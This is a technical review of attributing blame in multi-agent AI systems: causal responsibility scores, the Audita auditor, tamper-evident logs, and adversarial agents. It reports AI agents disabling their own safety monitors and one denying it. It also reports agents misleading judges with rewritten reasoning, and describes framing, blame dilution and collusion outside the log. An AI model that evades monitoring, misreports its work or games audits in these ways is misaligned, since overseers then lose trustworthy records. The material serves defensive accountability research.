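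An investigator should therefore withhold a ranking, or part of one, when the order changes with sampling noise or with a choice that reasonable people could make differently. A rough ranking can still be useful inside the company. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that automation can reduce the work of deciding where to look first even when it is too inaccurate for verdicts. Its example is a planner that chooses an obsolete interface, a worker that builds on it as planned, and a verifier that reports the failure. Anyone who names a culprit in that case should also state which decision broke a working project.

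### When nobody is responsible

An attribution method should be able to name no culprit, because sometimes no agent is to blame. If the bank sent a correct payment to the wrong account, no agent in the invoice office caused the loss. If the forgery was flawless and every agent followed its instructions, several agents contributed to the loss but none was at fault.

The usual benchmarks don't encourage judges to withhold blame. Every log in Who&When comes from a failed run with a labeled error, and under the standard scoring described in *ReCast*, a judge that finds no error gets no credit. Some newer instructions do allow judges to withhold blame. Qiao and colleagues let the model return an empty list of agents, and tell it to leave out agents that only followed another's faulty instructions, unless their own action also contributed. *AECG* (2026), which asks whether a stored skill contributed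 to a failure, uses two independent judges that must test rival explanations, such as a broken tool, and abstain if the evidence is weak.

Allowing a judge to abstain may not stop it from naming an agent when none is responsible. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents caused by an outside event, with no agent's action on the path to the harm. Language-model judges named an agent every time, in all three of the reading procedures from Who&When, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A statistical detector that looks for the most unusual message also picked an agent every time, because one message is always the most unusual. Du and Chen's system named no agent. This is expected, since the system considers only actions with a recorded path to the harm, and these accidents had none.

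Judges don't always accuse somebody, however. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents, each of which reported on its own step. A language model then audited the reports, with a prompt stating that there might or might not be a defect. In 7,996 runs with no defect and no complaint from any agent, the auditor accused nobody. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, it named an innocent party in 34.4% of the runs with one model acting as the agents, and in 62.6% with another. An earlier version of the prompt had wrongly stated that a defect existed, and the auditor accepted this claim in 62.3% and 83.3% of the runs in which no agent had complained.

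The two results are compatible. Nothing had gone wrong in Arslan's runs, whereas Du and Chen's judges were looking at a real accident and seem to have assumed that an accident must have a culprit. Investigations of harm always resemble the second case, because they start after something has gone wrong.

### Keeping cause and fault apart

A causal ranking is not a ranking of fault. For that, an investigator needs the four elements of negligence that Du and Chen take from the law:

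- *Duty* is what the agent had to do.
- *Breach* is a failure to do it.
- *Causation* is the agent's contribution to the outcome.
- *Harm* is what the outcome cost.

In a variant of the earlier case where the forgery was flawless and B approved it without opening the file, the clerk also misfiles the copy. The harm is the amount of the payment.

| Agent | Duty | Breach | Degree of responsibility | Finding |
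|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Run the listed checks | No | 1 | Involved, not at fault |
| Approver A | Open the file before deciding | No | 1/2 | Involved, not at fault |
| Approver B | Open the file before deciding | Yes | 1/2 | Culpable |
| Clerk | File the copy correctly | Yes | 0 | Broke a duty, with no effect on the loss |

The only culpable agent is tied with one blameless agent and ranks below another, so the causal scores alone can't identify it.

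The finding against B shows a weakness in Du and Chen's rule, which requires a breach and a contribution to the harm, but not that the breach made a difference. If the forgery was flawless, B would have approved it even after opening the file. Negligence law normally requires that keeping the duty would have prevented the harm. An investigator can add this test by replaying B's decision with the file open. If B still approves, the investigator should report that B broke a duty and contributed to the loss, but that the breach made no difference to the loss.

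Every entry in the "breach" column also depends on who wrote the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the duty standard and kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed, every causal score stayed the same, but findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. In the invoice office, B would be cleared if its instructions had allowed it to rely on the reader's mark. A finding of fault therefore means little unless the report states the standard used, preferably one that the company set before the loss.

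### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen's system, Audita, is the most complete attempt so far to carry out the whole investigation, from log to verdict. For each message, it first checks whether the effect the author committed to, such as a vehicle speeding up, happened and reached the state that made the outcome harmful. If a supervisor halted the vehicle before it could speed up, Audita excludes the order at this step, whatever it contained. It then searches for causes only among the remaining actions and assigns each a degree of responsibility.

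Audita then replays each cause it has found and reports it only if changing it lowers the risk of harm by a set margin. With models and simulators that repeat themselves exactly, one replay is enough. With hosted models, the observed drop in risk has to exceed the margin by

2 × √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

where n is the number of replays of each kind and α is the accepted chance of reporting a false cause. For α = 5%, this comes to 0.30 with 100 replays and 0.66 with 20. The warning in the earlier replay example lowered the risk by 0.40 in 20 runs of each kind, so it would fail this test even with a margin of zero. The rule is strict on purpose. Audita will sometimes miss a real cause, but it should rarely report a false one.

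In the duty test, the last step, Audita assesses an agent only by its own messages and what it had received, not by what other agents allege about it. In the mathematics team, a solver's final answer had to match its own working, and the aggregator had to combine the solvers' answers by the stated rule. For a missing action, such as a halt that nobody ordered, Audita works out what the supervisor's rules required and inserts the required halt into the replay.

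The verdict lists the four elements for each agent. It also marks agents that only passed on what they had received, which matters in long chains of command. If a planner orders a reckless route and two other agents relay the order faithfully, all three score 1 and tie in the causal ranking. The finding of breach distinguishes the planner from the other two.

### Accuracy on live failures

Du and Chen measure accuracy by responsibility error, the sum of the differences between the reported scores and the true ones. If two agents each have a true score of 1/2 and a method gives both 0, its error is 1. The average errors on the mathematics team's failures were as follows.

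| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge, reading the whole log at once | 0.589 |
| Changing one action at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its duty test | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The last two figures are too close to separate, since each varied by about 0.03 between sets of runs. The answers didn't help because they matter mainly when a solver keeps every duty, reasons consistently and still gets the problem wrong. Only the version with the answers counts this as a breach, and it isn't a fault under Du and Chen's true scores.

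The whole comparison uses degrees of responsibility, adjusted for duties, as the true scores, and these are what Audita computes. Shapley values divide a fixed total, so they would do badly on responsibility error even if every value were exact. For the forged invoice, the exact Shapley values for the reader and each approver are 1/3 below their degrees of responsibility, so the error is 1 even though both scores rank the agents identically.

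The duty test also accounts for Audita's lead. Without it, Audita did much worse than Shapley values, which were computed without any information about duties. A fairer comparison would apply the duty test to the Shapley scores too, clearing agents that broke no duty. Even without that change, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B (0.041 against 0.111). The results do support the narrower claim that naming one culprit describes these failures poorly, since most of them had two.

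### CulpaBench

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility where robots work near people. They found the true scores by re-running the simulation with particular commands removed. Audita's error was zero on every type of incident in the table.

| Incident | Error of the judge | Error of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two commands would have caused the accident | 0.500 | 0.833 |
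| The same two commands, but one machine was locked and never moved | 0.017 | 0.667 |
| A halt stopped a dangerous command, and a later one caused the accident | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| A supervisor failed to order a required halt | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Several agents passed on a reckless order | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The messages in the first two rows are identical. A judge that reads only the messages has to give the same answer to both, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Audita can tell them apart because it checks whether each command took effect. This comparison is the best evidence in the study for recording effects as well as commands, and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines responsibility.

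A further test used 74 incidents in which a robot started up while a worker was doing maintenance, because nobody had ordered the required halt. Du and Chen had finished building Audita before they ran these incidents, and it was right about all of them. Judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the silent supervisor among the suspects. An investigator who uses a judge should therefore give it a list of everyone who had a duty, including anyone missing from the log.

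Perfect scores mostly show that the program computes what it is meant to compute. The true scores come from separately written code, and comparing the two sets of scores revealed that an earlier version of Audita discarded every halt command, even when a badly timed halt had caused the accident. But both programs use the same definition of responsibility and the complete equations of the simulated world, which real incidents don't provide.

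The simulations are also only partly realistic. Du and Chen modeled them on 42 public records of robot accidents, in which missing safeguards were common. None contains two commands that were each sufficient to cause the accident, and only one contains a chain of delegation. Both structures may well be more common among language models, but no accident data show this yet.

Audita needs a system it can re-run and a log that contains all communication between the agents. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the log, Audita missed some of the responsibility but didn't shift it to other agents. The search also slows down as more actions interact, taking about one second for eight actions and a minute for 14.

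Audita loses its advantage when it has only an ordinary log. On Who&When, it identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while the same model used as a plain judge did so in 41.3–51.1%, depending on the procedure. DeFA has since done much better with a newer model. A company that has kept only chat logs would gain little from Audita.

### Testing the method before trusting the ranking

The published accuracy of any method was measured on other systems, so it is better to test the method on the system that failed, starting with planted faults. For each test, the investigator takes a successful run, plants a fault in one agent, confirms that the run now fails, and checks whether the method ranks that agent first. Some tests should include faults in two agents that back each other up, since many methods miss these.

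The faults also need to be spread evenly. Arslan planted each of 480 defects at one of five points in the supply chain, 96 at each point, so a method that always blamed the same agent would be right 20% of the time. This mattered because, when a record was missing, one of the models acting as the agents blamed the first company in the chain in 95% of its accusations. Small tests also leave a lot of doubt, since a method that finds 27 of 30 planted faults could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Natural failures are usually harder to trace than planted ones.

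Cases in which no agent is at fault measure how often the method makes false accusations. Successful runs are easy to collect but aren't enough, because a judge that accuses nobody when nothing is wrong may still accuse an agent after an accident. The investigator should also stage harms that come from outside, such as a bank error, and include a few false alarms raised by agents. If the method accuses nobody in 30 such cases, its true rate of false accusations could still be almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases with no accusations.

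Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. A study by In and colleagues found that different language models disagreed about failed steps much more than repeated readings by one model did. Repeated readings by the same model may therefore agree because they make the same mistake.

Methods can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same source. In 95% of runs, Arslan's auditor chose a culprit that one of the agents had already suggested. When the agents used one of the two models, none of them named the true source in 59.5% of the runs with a defect, and the auditor found it in only 4.1% of those runs. Deleting only the line in which each agent gave its suspicion raised this to 45.2%. But when the agents had been right, deleting the line lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. An investigator can read the log with and without the agents'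 suspicions. If the culprit changes when they are removed, the original accusation probably came from them.

The investigator should compare the methods' results separately for each position in the ranking. For the forged invoice, the results agree on the reader and the clerk, but difference rewards and COMA assign the approvers a score of zero. A replay with both approvals removed settles the disagreement, and the investigator can then report the reader first, the approvers tied for second, and the clerk cleared.

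## When someone alters the record

Every method so far relies on the log being unaltered. But the people and agents an investigator might blame can often access the log first, and changing a single entry can change the ranking.

| Alteration | In the invoice office | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Forging an entry | Someone adds an approval by B, which in fact refused | B appears to share A's responsibility |
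| Deleting an entry | Someone removes A's approval | A's score falls from 1/2 to 0, and B's rises from 1/2 to 1 |
| Reordering entries | Someone moves A's approval to after the payment run | A's approval seems to have come too late |
| Showing different histories | The operator gives the insurer one log and B's vendor another | The insurer and the vendor reach different rankings |

Few systems do much to protect their logs from alteration. Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels (unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed) and found cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

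### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

A digital signature protects a single entry. An agent uses its own secret key to compute the signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without B's secret key, nobody can forge an approval in B's name or change one that B has signed.

But a signature shows who wrote an entry, not whether it is true. The reader's signed statement that the forged invoice is genuine passes the check. Signatures alone also can't reveal a deletion, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid.

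A hash chain ties the entries together. The hash stored with each entry covers both the entry itself and the previous hash:

hashᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hashᵢ₋₁)

Each log entry is stored with a hash that depends on the entry before it, so if someone changes or removes entry 50, the hash stored with entry 51 no longer matches. But someone can remove the last entry without breaking a link, because nothing follows it. Someone who controls the whole log can also recompute every hash after the change, which produces a new chain with no breaks. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that keeps its audit chain off the machine the agents run on, acknowledges that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would expose such a rewrite.

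A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one entry without reading the rest. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the outsider recomputes the root.

Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a log of a million entries has 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and the proof takes 20 hashes. At the common length of 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. The insurer could use this proof to check A's approval without seeing the company's other invoices.

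Merkle trees can also prove that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged. According to *Right to History* (2026), public logs of this kind already protect billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Neither proof shows that the log contains everything that happened, and both are only as trustworthy as the root.

### Independent witnesses

If the operator holds the only copy of the root, it can build a second tree with a different root and show each party whichever it prefers. So it has to give the root to someone who wouldn't help it cheat. Du and Chen suggest that the operator, the vendors and the insurer all sign the root of each batch of entries. Two different signed roots for the same batch would then prove that someone had kept two histories.

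Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish the roots on a public blockchain instead, which suits parties with no witness they all trust. To test what each layer of protection adds, they made each type of alteration at ten points in a log of 10,000 simulated events. The table shows how many of the ten they detected.

| Alteration | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
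|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering entries | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeping two histories | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry. The Merkle tree caught those because its root already covered that entry, but this works only if the attacker can't also replace the root. Only the published roots exposed a second history, since each version was internally consistent. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing a root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper blockchains.

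Publishing a root protects only the entries it covers. Someone who takes over the machine can still alter newer entries and write whatever they like from then on. So the invoice office should publish a root just before the evening payment run, which would protect both approvals before anyone had a loss to explain. An operator could also delay publication on purpose, so somebody has to check that roots are published on time. A root doesn't contain the log entries, so if every copy of the log disappears, the root proves only that a log existed.

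### Events that never reached the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its contents, from its completeness, meaning that it contains every relevant event. Checking signatures or hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to authorise every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. The mail gateway delivered the email, but the server that issues authorisations has no record of one. Even if the agent's log is intact, an auditor needs the other two records to show that the email broke the policy. If the server's log for that hour were missing, nobody could say whether the email complied, and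 under Zhao and colleagues' rules the auditor would report this and name the missing record.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain can detect falsification by the software that writes the log. This software, called a harness, runs the agent, calls its tools and records what happens. They gave one harness a hash chain, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a log kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

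The outside log records two things the harness can't avoid doing: exchanging messages with the model, and starting programs or changing files. A program then compares the two logs to find entries the harness left out, which appear only in the outside log, and entries it invented or changed, which appear only in its own. Dai and colleagues tested this comparison on runs with a model they had not used before, with the rules fixed in advance, and it caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. It reported no invented or changed entries in 84 unaltered logs.

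It found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, had left out tool calls requested by the model in 19 of its 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it. An investigator who finds a gap shouldn't assume that someone was hiding something.

The operator could still falsify the outside log, but the log can be checked against the model provider's own copies of the model calls, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from these runs, and every one matched the outside log exactly.

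Even a record of the messages sent to the model can be wrong, because a harness can give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed software tests as passed, and the false result appeared in the messages to the model. Only the outside record of how each program ended showed the failures, and it did so in all 11 runs where a test had failed. That record doesn't include the program's full output, so it could miss subtler falsification. The experiments also covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

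Recent incidents show why agents shouldn't be able to switch off their own logging. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One of them denied this to the programmer. OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases. It had not determined whether the two agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. Either way, part of the record is missing, and an investigator can't rely on the agent's own account to fill the gap.

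### Readers who miss alterations

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an outside record. Dai and colleagues gave readers 115 original logs and a copy of each with one alteration, without saying which were altered.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
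| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by distrusting two in five of the genuine logs.

An agent can also mislead a judge through what it writes about its own work, without altering anyone else's entries. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agents' stated reasoning in 800 runs of web tasks, leaving their actions and the results unchanged. This raised the judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. Better prompts and more computation for the judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

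That study only tested judges that decide whether agents had done their tasks, but a judge that accepts an agent's account of its own success will probably also accept the agent's claim to have made a check it skipped. An investigator can have the judge read the actions and results first, then add the agent's reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. If B wrote that it had examined the invoice, the log should contain the tool call that opened the file.

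### Forged and deleted entries in Audita

Du and Chen tested Audita against forgery and deletion. Audita checks every entry's signature and its place in the sealed record before computing scores, and leaves failed entries out of the causal analysis. Du and Chen made the same forgeries in the signed log and in an unsigned copy with identical text. On the unsigned copy, the responsibility error rose to 0.365, and the forgeries shifted blame to an innocent agent in all 450 tests. The forgeries didn't change the verdict on the signed log.

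The second result follows from the design, and Du and Chen call the matching proof a "mechanism check". The first result is more informative because it shows how badly a good scoring method can fail when someone can edit its input.

Signatures can't stop someone from deleting an entry. But if the batch already has a published root, the sealed record shows that an entry is missing and who wrote it, though not what it contained. Audita then takes each combination of missing entries that fits the remaining evidence, computes the scores with those entries present and the others absent, and reports each agent's lowest and highest score. In the invoice office, this would give the following results.

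| What someone deletes | Reader | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A's approval | 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Both approvals | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| The reader's pass | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If A's missing entry was an approval, A and B share the responsibility as before. Otherwise, B's approval alone released the money. If both agents' entries are missing, at least one must have been an approval, because the money went out. Deleting the record of the reader's pass hides nothing, since the software never pays without a pass.

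The true history is always one of the combinations, so the true score lies within the interval. A can lower the bottom of its interval to 0 by deleting its approval, but the top stays at 1/2 and the report lists the missing entry under A's name. The deletion therefore makes A's score uncertain but does not clear A.

The deletion raises the top of B's interval from 1/2 to 1 but can't raise the bottom. Someone who looked only at the tops of the intervals would now put more blame on B. Du and Chen accept this because the surviving evidence can't rule out that B was the only approver. Someone who gives agents the benefit of the doubt by judging them on the bottom of their intervals would treat B no worse than before.

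In 450 deletion tests, the interval always contained the true score, the responsibility error never exceeded 0.122, and Audita flagged every deletion and identified the missing entry's author. Some deletions are innocent. For example, *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old entries for privacy but keeps their hashes and records the erasure in the chain. An investigator would still get a wide interval, but would know that the erasure caused it.

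These guarantees depend on two assumptions. The first is that the batch was sealed before the deletion. In an unsealed batch, someone could delete A's approval without being detected, leaving A with a score of 0 and B with 1.

The second is that nobody steals a key. With B's secret key, a thief could sign an approval that B never gave, and Audita would attribute it to B. Du and Chen leave the protection of keys to existing methods. In the invoice office, the company might well store all four agents' keys, and could then sign anything in any agent's name. B's vendor would then have good reason to object to a signed log. Signatures also don't help against an agent that does harm under its own valid key, since its entries are genuine.

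### When only the text survives

Sometimes the log is gone and the investigator has only what the agents wrote, perhaps because someone pasted it into a report. Implicit Execution Tracing, the method that Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed for this situation, hides each agent's identity in its choice of words:

1. Each agent has a secret key. Whenever its model chooses the next token, the key makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. Which tokens it favours depends on the preceding text.
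2. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window of 64 tokens along the text and scores how well each key explains the words in it.
3. Where the best-scoring key changes, the auditor marks a boundary, then assigns each passage to the agent whose key fits it best.

This method attributed over 80% of tokens correctly, compared with less than 33% for language models asked to divide up the text by reading it. The hidden signal did not significantly affect the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

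The hidden signals help much less with finding the agent at fault. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and ran the three standard judging procedures. The judge named the right agent in at most 4.2% of cases, since the logs no longer contained names to choose from. Restoring the names from the hidden signals raised this to 21.5–24.5%, compared with 33–54% when the names were never removed. Random guessing is right 20.6% of the time on the benchmark as a whole, so most of the improvement may come simply from giving the judge a list of names.

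The method also requires every agent to carry the signal before anything goes wrong, and a company that rents its models usually can't change how they choose words. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five percentage points, and so did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to erase or forge the signal. The signal also shows up only in reasonably long text. In the invoice office, the most important entries are a mark of "genuine" and two approvals, which are far too short to carry it.

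## When hostile agents leave genuine entries

Signatures and sealed records make it hard to forge an entry or delete one unnoticed, but they don't stop an agent from doing harm under its own name. If approver B works for the fraudster and signs a real approval of the forged invoice, the log passes every check. Du and Chen don't count this as an attack on the log, since the entry correctly identifies B as its author.

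An agent that expects an investigation can choose its actions to influence the scores. It can involve more agents in causing the harm, which lowers each one's score, or it can make the harm depend on an innocent agent. The resulting scores are correct because the agent has changed what happened rather than the record of it. It can also plan with an accomplice without the log recording it.

### Diluting responsibility

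Suppose the fraudster controls a third approver, C, which also approves the forged invoice. The software still needs only one approval.

| | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Each approver's degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Reader's Shapley value | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Each approver's Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Each approver's degree falls because it now has two backups instead of one. Its Shapley value falls because it is decisive only if it joins after the reader and before both other approvers, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. With n approvers, each has a Shapley value of 1/(n(n + 1)) and the reader has n/(n + 1). So as the number of approvers grows, their combined share shrinks and the reader's share grows, even though the reader may have done nothing wrong.

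Filling the log with harmless messages doesn't have this effect. When Du and Chen flooded a log with an innocent agent's irrelevant commands, neither Audita nor the methods they compared it with assigned that agent more responsibility. C's approval changes the scores because it could have released the payment.

Dilution also doesn't excuse a breach of duty. Audita treats any contribution as enough for culpability, so an approver that never opened the file is still culpable at 1/3. Dilution is more dangerous for people who use the scores alone. An insurer that divides the bill by Shapley value would charge the reader's vendor more, and an operator that ignores scores below 0.1 would stop looking at the approvers once C joined them.

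### One agent under several names

A's vendor could register A a second time as C and approve the invoice from both accounts. The payment rule and the log entries would look the same as if A and C were separate agents, so any formula that uses only those would give the same result in both cases.

Even if the investigator later discovers which names belong to A and adds up their Shapley values, the result can still be misleading. It depends on how the software treats A's names. If any one of them can approve a payment, the others act as spares. If all of them must sign before A's approval counts, each is a necessary part of it. When A uses m names, its total is the same in both cases:

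A's total = m / ((m + 1)(m + 2))

| Names used by A | A's total | B and reader, if any one of A's names is enough | B and reader, if all of A's names must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 and 0.67 | 0.17 and 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 and 0.80 | 0.30 and 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.01 and 0.91 | 0.41 and 0.51 |

Adding a second name doesn't lower A's total responsibility score, though each name shows only half of it. Each name from the third on does lower the total. Spare names shift responsibility to the reader, while names that must all sign shift it mainly to B. B then ends up with five times A's score, even though B's actions haven't changed.

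Treating all the names with one owner as a single player fixes this, as it does when an agent splits its work into many messages. The scores then return to 2/3 for the reader and 1/6 for each approver, and the approvers' degrees of responsibility return to 1/2. Du and Chen's proof that an agent can't change its degree by splitting up a command covers only messages that have the same author and work only in combination. If A sends two approvals under one name and either would release the payment, the smallest cause contains both of them and B's approval, so A's and B's degrees each drop to 1/3.

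Grouping names requires knowing who owns them, and the log may not record this. A company can record ownership in advance by tying every key to a named legal owner, and can limit how many approvers one owner may run. Neither measure helps if the fraudster recruits approvers with different owners.

### Making an innocent agent a cause

Suppose approver A is away and B works for the fraudster. B decides to approve the forged invoice only if the clerk has filed a copy, and to cite that copy as its reason. The clerk files the copy as usual, B approves, and the company pays. Without the filing, B would have refused and the company would not have paid. The clerk is now a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as B and the reader. Replays would confirm this, because B's approval does depend on the filing.

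Du and Chen call this attack conditioning. They also describe inevitability rigging, in which the attacker withdraws a backup. Suppose A is at work and approves the invoice after running every check in its instructions. B normally approves whatever the reader passes, and if it did so here, A and B would each have a degree of 1/2. But B is the attacker and refuses. The money goes out on A's approval alone, so A's degree rises to 1. B now looks like the only careful approver. Its refusal isn't a cause of the payment, because the money would also have gone out if B had approved.

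Du and Chen ran both attacks in their simulated robot facility. In conditioning, the attacker gave a dangerous speed command and cited the victim's harmless message as the reason. In inevitability rigging, the attacker was supposed to send a second vehicle through a corridor, where a collision would then have happened whatever the victim did. It gave a harmless command instead, so whether a collision happened depended on the victim's choice of route. The victim's degree of responsibility reached 1 in all 600 incidents, but Audita found the victim culpable in none of them. Ranking the agents by causal responsibility alone would have put the victim first, or tied for first, in every incident.

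### Why Audita doesn't convict the framed agent

Audita's protection depends on the company writing duties that an auditor can check from the agent's own conduct and the messages it had received. Du and Chen call these duties content-determined. "Open the file before approving" can qualify, but "Never approve a forged invoice" can't, because the log doesn't show whether an invoice is forged.

Du and Chen prove that if every duty has this form, Audita can find an agent culpable only when that agent's own conduct broke a duty. This holds even if all the other agents conspire against it and tamper with the sealed log afterwards. The proof relies on the fact that a finding of culpability requires evidence of a breach, which has to come from the accused agent's own conduct. Nobody else can sign entries in its name, and other agents' accusations don't count as evidence.

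Du and Chen acknowledge that the theorem holds because they designed the system that way. The 600 tests therefore show that the program follows its design. They derived the attacks from their own theory and say the tests don't cover everything an adversary might try. Their guarantees also require that investigators can re-run the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through the log, and that nobody steals a signing key.

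The theorem also gives little protection to an agent that attackers can persuade to break its rules. Suppose an accomplice tells B that someone has already examined the file, and B approves it without opening it. Audita would find B culpable, because B did break its duty. An agent is safe from such a finding only if it keeps its duties whatever messages it receives, and language models are not that reliable. An investigator should therefore read the messages a culpable agent received before deciding what to do about the agent.

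### Tracing the framing

A second theorem deals with the attacker. It requires a reference policy for each agent that specifies how the agent should have behaved, such as the vendor's original agent with clean instructions. The investigator gives the reference policy the same inputs the real agent had and records each difference in behavior as a deviation.

If the attackers' deviations raised an innocent agent's degree of responsibility, reversing all of them lowers it, so there must be some smallest set of deviations whose reversal lowers it. Du and Chen call this set a blame-shift certificate. Anyone who can replay the system can check it by comparing runs with and without those deviations. Each attacker also gets a framing score, calculated with the same formula as Audita's degree of responsibility, but with deviations in place of events.

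In the clerk's case, B deviated by waiting for the filed copy. An approver following the reference policy would have approved or refused without looking at the clerk's work, so reversing this deviation alone clears the clerk, and B's framing score is 1. If two attackers had deviated and the clerk's degree fell only when both were reversed, each attacker would score 1/2. Attackers can therefore dilute this score as well, although Du and Chen prove that deviations with no effect don't change it.

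The certificate doesn't show intent. When B framed A by refusing the forged invoice, B deviated from its usual policy but did the right thing. In such cases, Du and Chen call an agent culpable for framing only if its deviation also broke a duty. This rule protects both an honest approver that happens to refuse and a hostile one that refuses in order to expose A.

They tested this rule with an attack on the certificate. The attacker drove a vehicle dangerously fast near a person, so a supervisor halted the victim's vehicle and then let it continue. The halt was justified, but the delay put the vehicle in the person's path on the way back. The halt was a deviation that helped make the victim decisive, so it received a framing score. In 330 runs, Audita always named the real attacker and never found the supervisor culpable.

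The result depends on the reference policy, because a different one produces different deviations and possibly a different certificate. A company should therefore register the policies before anything goes wrong. If an investigator has to choose one afterwards, Du and Chen require them to disclose this.

### What no audit of a log can certify

An ideal auditor would never find an agent at fault if it kept all its duties, and would always find an agent at fault if its wrong output caused harm. Du and Chen prove that no auditor limited to the log can do both if honest mistakes are possible. Suppose the reader agent ran every required check on a flawless forgery, accepted it as genuine, and caused harm as a result. The auditor would have to clear the agent to meet the first requirement and find it at fault to meet the second.

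More detailed duties wouldn't remove the conflict. For any proposed answer to any mathematics problem, there could be a log in which a solver reaches that answer through consistent working. If a set of duties caught every harmful wrong answer and cleared every right one, applying it to this log would show whether the answer was right. The log doesn't contain the correct answer, so the auditor would have to be able to mark the problem. A human auditor with the same log faces the same limit.

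A hostile agent can avoid blame even when all its log entries are true. Suppose the reader is working with the fraudster and knows that the forgery will pass every check. The reader runs the checks, records the results truthfully and passes the invoice. Its entries are identical to those of an honest reader that was deceived, so Audita has to treat the two alike and finds neither culpable. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside this run, such as contact between the reader and the fraudster, or a pattern of passing forgeries from the same source.

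### Coordination outside the log

If the reader and B plan through a private channel, they look in the log like two agents that each made a mistake. In Du and Chen's test, where 31% of the coordination happened outside the log, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but shifted none of it to another agent in 1,200 simulated incidents.

Investigators shouldn't rely on that last result in other settings. In the invoice office, overwriting A's approval removed A from the graph and made B look like the only approver. The 0.157 also applies only to this simulation, since one private message can matter more than a hundred others. Du and Chen therefore say that Audita clears an agent only on the certified evidence, which leaves open what else the agent did.

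An investigator can look for signs of private coordination in the agents' behavior. Alqithami suggests monitoring the mutual information between pairs of agents, which measures how much one agent's recent actions reveal about the other's. Collusion could produce a high value, but so could using the same model or reading the same document. Approvers A and B would score high without colluding if both approved whatever the reader passed.

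### Ranking agents to catch attackers

Some systems rank agents during a run so they can stop hostile ones. Alqithami's Adaptive Accountability Framework raises an alarm when the group's behavior drifts from a norm. It then ranks the agents by their responsibility for recent events and penalizes or restricts those at the top.

The main test of the ranking was a simulated game in which agents share a limited resource. With 10% of the agents hostile, the framework's top-ranked accuracy was 0.97, which presumably means that the agent ranked first was hostile in 97% of cases. If so, naming any one of the ten attackers in a group of 100 would count as a success. The figure also leaves out cases where the framework produced no responsibility score, and Alqithami doesn't report how many there were.

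The game is also easier than most investigations because a violation is an oversized request by a single agent, so the log shows who committed it. The test doesn't show whether the ranking can find an agent that does harm through other agents.

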